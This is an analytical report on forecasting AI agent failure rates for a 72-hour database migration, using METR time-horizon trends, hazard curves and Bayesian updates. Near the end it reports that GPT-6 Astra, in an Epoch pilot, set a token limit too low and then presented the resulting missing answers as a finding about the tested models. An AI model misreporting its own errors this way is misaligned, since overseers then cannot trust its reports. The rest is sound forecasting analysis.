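| Forecast failure rate | Revised, if worth 2 runs | Revised, if worth 10 runs | Revised, if worth 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The forecast's weight should depend on how accurate the forecasting method has been in back-tests. For a forecast f and a typical error d, a matching weight is f(1 − f)/d² − 1. If forecasts near 50% are typically off by 15 percentage points, they should get a weight of about 10. Nobody has a record of forecasts at 72 times the tested length, so a weight of 50 would be hard to justify.

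Ten runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. The 50% forecast with a weight of 2 treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the runs. After the runs, the revised rate is 33%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 61%.

### Signs that an extrapolation is failing

*The hazard changes during the run.* Comparing early and late failures directly can mislead, because agents fail hard tasks early. Zhao's check avoids this problem. The tester runs each task twice and counts the tasks on which neither run has failed by the halfway point. If the hazard is constant within each task, a single run reaches the end as often as two runs both reach halfway. If both runs reach hour 4 on 60% of tasks but only 40% of runs reach hour 8, the hazard must be rising on at least some tasks, however much the tasks differ. The check requires testers to record at fixed points whether each run is still on track.

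*Longer runs fail in new ways.* If failures in the 300 short episodes came from date formats and failures in the 16-hour runs come from lost instructions, the short tests measured a different kind of failure. In a project-scale benchmark that Peng and colleagues cite, none of the 71 runs with context compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to need it.

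*The forecast depends on whether the risk of failure is constant per hour or per step.* Suppose the agent takes 180 steps an hour in long runs instead of 120. The company's forecast stays at 48% if the risk is constant per hour, but falls to 34% if it is constant per step. If the company can't explain which assumption is right, it should report both results.

*Failures cluster by task or date.* A single outage can affect all ten runs done on the same weekend. If the outcomes of ten runs have a correlation of 0.2, they provide only about as much information as 3.6 independent runs, and the update should count them as 3.6. Zhao found no clear evidence that the outcomes of METR runs started at about the same time agreed more than those of runs from different sessions, but the test had at most a 13% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. A multilevel model like those in *HiBayES* (2025) can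 estimate the variation between tasks or dates along with the overall failure rate.

### What an honest report states

The table shows what the company could report before and after ten full-length runs, three of which failed. Each earlier forecast is given the same weight as ten runs.

| | Before the full-length runs | After them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of failure | The agent does not complete the migration | Same |
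| Clock | Agent hours, at 120 steps an hour | Same |
| Curves | Constant hazard, Weibull and log-logistic | Same, each updated |
| Longest tested length | 1 hour (300 episodes, 3 failures) | 72 hours (10 runs, 3 failures) |
| Multiple extrapolated | 72 | 1 |
| Dependence allowed for | Compaction, expired logins and outages, as independent causes | Also any interactions that occurred in the ten runs |
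| Forecast success across models | 34% to 88% | 52% to 79% |

The range in the last row covers differences between forecasting models but not sampling error. For the constant-hazard model alone, the original 3 failures gave a range of 15% to 82%, which the report should also include. Peng and colleagues recommend fixing the stages, checkpoints and budgets before testing. They also recommend calling a gap between expected and observed success robust only if it has the same sign under every reasonable choice declared in advance.

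Interventions and harmful acts need their own tables. Even if ten full-length runs produce no leak of customer records, leaks could still occur on up to 26% of weekends, at 95% confidence.

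## Projecting failure rates to future models

The company's tests cover only one AI model, and a better one may come out before the migration starts. The company could repeat all its tests on the new model. It could also try to predict the new failure rate from the growth in METR's time horizons, because a model that can complete longer tasks should fail less often on short ones.

### How fast horizons have grown

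In March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision gave much shorter doubling times for recent years. According to Faisal, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
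| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

Much of the change in January came from the tasks. On METR's old suite, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, released 21 months later. That is four doublings, or one every 5.2 months. On the new suite, the same two models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

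Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Fithian and Nguyen found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. The best models' horizons crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years required little improvement in ability. Horizons have kept doubling quickly on longer tasks, which suggests that the models' underlying ability has since improved faster than before.

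### From a longer horizon to fewer failures

Predicting a failure rate from this trend requires assuming that the success curve keeps its shape and only its scale changes. An agent's chance of success then depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the agent's horizon. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year, an 8-hour task next year will be as easy for the best agent as a 48-minute task is now.

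Suppose today's best agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The table shows how often it would fail an 8-hour task under each of the three curves fitted earlier to METR's data.

| Curve | Failure now | In a year, doubling every 7 months | In a year, doubling every 3.6 months | Time to reach 1% failure, doubling every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 13% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 14 months |
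| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 21% | 8.9% | 3.7% | 20 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 23% | 12% | 6.4% | 28 months |

Once failures are rare, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the Weibull failure rate by about 2^(−κ). The failure rate halves if κ is 1 but falls by only a third if κ is 0.6. The shape of the curve can therefore matter more than the speed of progress. After a year, the agent fails 4.1% of 8-hour tasks with a constant hazard and the slow doubling time, which is less than with the Weibull curve and the fast doubling time.

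### Whether the curve keeps its shape

The main evidence for a fixed shape is that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which is why METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

METR calculates both of an agent's horizons from one curve, fitted to the same passes and failures, so the agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. The trends can still diverge because METR fits a separate β for each agent, whereas a single β for every agent would make them match by construction.

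We can infer little about the shape of the curve relating success to task length from the growth of the 50% horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, reproduced the exponential trend with β fixed at 0.7, using only each model's overall accuracy and ignoring which tasks it passed.

Results for individual models raise a doubt about the fixed shape. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 25% of its 50% horizon. That share fell to 22% for o3 (20 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes) and 18% for GPT-5 (25 minutes against 2 hours 17 minutes), based on METR figures listed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, it was only about 10%, with an 80% horizon of a little over an hour and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold.

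If that pattern is real, agents have become able to do much longer tasks without becoming reliable at the same pace. But the pattern may not be real, because METR changed its tasks in between, and a few careless failures on easy tasks lowered the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6. METR's correction for noise in the human times would bring Opus 4.6's share back up to 18%. Hamilton's estimates of κ also hardly changed from one model to the next. A cautious forecaster could still allow for a small drop in κ. If κ fell from 0.6 to 0.5 over the year, the failure rate on the 8-hour task would fall to 9% instead of 6.4%.

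### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would reach a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and on 5 March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

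Faisal reports a horizon of about one working week for November, which is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again and most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

Other forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Forecasts of the 80% horizon could miss by more. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the scenario *AI 2027* predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Two months later, Opus 4.6 reached a little over an hour.

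In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) accounted for a large share of computing spending. The 3.6-month estimate shows no return to the old seven-month pace so far.

The doubling time is much better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler redid METR's analysis in November 2026, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The doubling time could still be biased if more skilled people did the harder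 tasks, because those tasks would look too short, and so would the horizons of the newest models. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

At a 3.6-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. The factor matters more when applying METR's curve to a particular job today. METR times people with little knowledge of the project, such as new hires, so a job that takes a company's own engineers 8 hours might count as 18 hours on METR's scale. For the agent with a 40-hour horizon, that change would raise the predicted failure rate from 13% to 27% with a constant hazard, and from 23% to 35% with the Weibull curve.

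### Whether horizons will outgrow every task

Some forecasters expect growth to continue or speed up. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In November 2026, the group relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

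The shape of the curve would still matter if progress were faster. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months now, the horizon would grow a hundredfold over the next year. The failure rate on the 8-hour task would then be 0.14% with a constant hazard and 1.6% with the Weibull curve.

Cotra gives a different reason to think that agents could soon handle work of any length: longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but teams routinely split month-long projects, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If long projects could always be divided this way, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

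Cotra's argument depends on the word "consistently". Six months of full-time work is about thirteen 80-hour pieces. An agent that completes each piece 80% of the time would complete all thirteen about 5% of the time if nobody caught and redid the failures. A 90% chance of completing the project would require 99.2% reliability on each piece. Opus 4.6 was far less reliable than that on long tasks. Cotra writes that it solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

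### Whether the trend reflects training for the test

Critics doubt that METR's trend describes work in general. During 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Public documents describe the tasks, most of which are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems, since developers want to improve those skills anyway.

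METR staff and other commenters replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve. One METR employee, speaking personally, said the trend arises because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter compared raw scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon roughly tripled, but the share of failed tasks only fell from 34% to 25%. Both descriptions are correct, but a company that wants to know how many jobs will fail needs the failure rate for its own jobs.

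The objection about training is harder to answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly targeted these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

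METR's November update added such tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few of these tasks to calculate a doubling time for them.

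### Whether reliability lags on real work

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that agents are much less reliable on ordinary assignments than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents affect the company's own research, reports a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours on such work, compared with about a working week on METR's suite. Success rates also vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (the software that runs a finished model).

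According to Faisal, Naam calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real work and nine minutes for Google's. If OpenAI's 50% and 80% figures describe comparable work, its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. This would mean a κ of about 0.5, so failures on short tasks would fall slowly even if the 50% horizon grew a lot. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from METR's trend.

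Part of the gap may come from impossible assignments, which Naam lists among the critics' objections. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver. If 15% of assignments are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon look very short. The growth data also cover only four months.

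Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and held them to the same standard as employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard.

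These scores show why steady progress may bring little reliability for a long time, although they can't be converted into failure rates or horizons. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. If it meets each requirement 65% of the time, it meets all ten 1.3% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it meets all ten 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

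The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An automatic check that every run had finished and the report was complete would not have caught this mistake.

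The evidence supports using METR's trend for well-specified software work that a program can check. For work that depends on judgement, neither the length of METR's horizons nor their growth rate is a reliable guide. The company's migration includes both kinds of work. A program can count the rows that arrive in the new database, but deciding what to do with two customer records that contradict each other takes judgement.

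### Applying the trend to the migration

Suppose a new model has twice the horizon of the one the company tested. If the hazard is constant and the company's work follows METR's trend, the hourly failure rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, and the forecast chance of running for 72 hours without a failure rises from 48% to 70%. With the Weibull curve, that chance rises from 88% to 92%.

These forecasts leave out compaction, expired logins and provider outages, which brought the constant-hazard forecast down to 34%. If the new model is better only at ordinary work, a doubled horizon would raise that forecast to 48%. Even a tenfold increase would raise it only to about 65%, because the other causes alone would still ruin 31% of migrations. A better model may also cope better with a lost summary or an expired login, but METR's short, self-contained tasks are poor evidence of that. The company can probably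 gain more by fixing the logins than by waiting for the next model.

The company could check whether its own failure rate follows the trend by running the same episodes on an older model. If the horizon grew fourfold between the two models, failures should fall by a factor of 4 with a constant hazard and by a factor of 2.3 with κ = 0.6. If the older model fails 9 of 300 episodes and the newer one fails 3, the observed factor is 3, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 17. Distinguishing the two predictions would take at least 1,700 episodes with each model. Harder episodes would produce more failures, so the comparison would need fewer episodes.

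Progress also makes short tests less informative. If the hourly failure rate falls tenfold in a year, the company will need 3,000 one-hour episodes to see the three failures that it now sees in 300. It should therefore lengthen its episodes as models improve, which also reduces how far it has to extrapolate.

The trend can't be used to forecast leaks of customer records, because a time horizon measures only whether agents complete their tasks. The company should test each new model for forbidden actions from scratch, and keep blocking outside addresses whichever model it uses.
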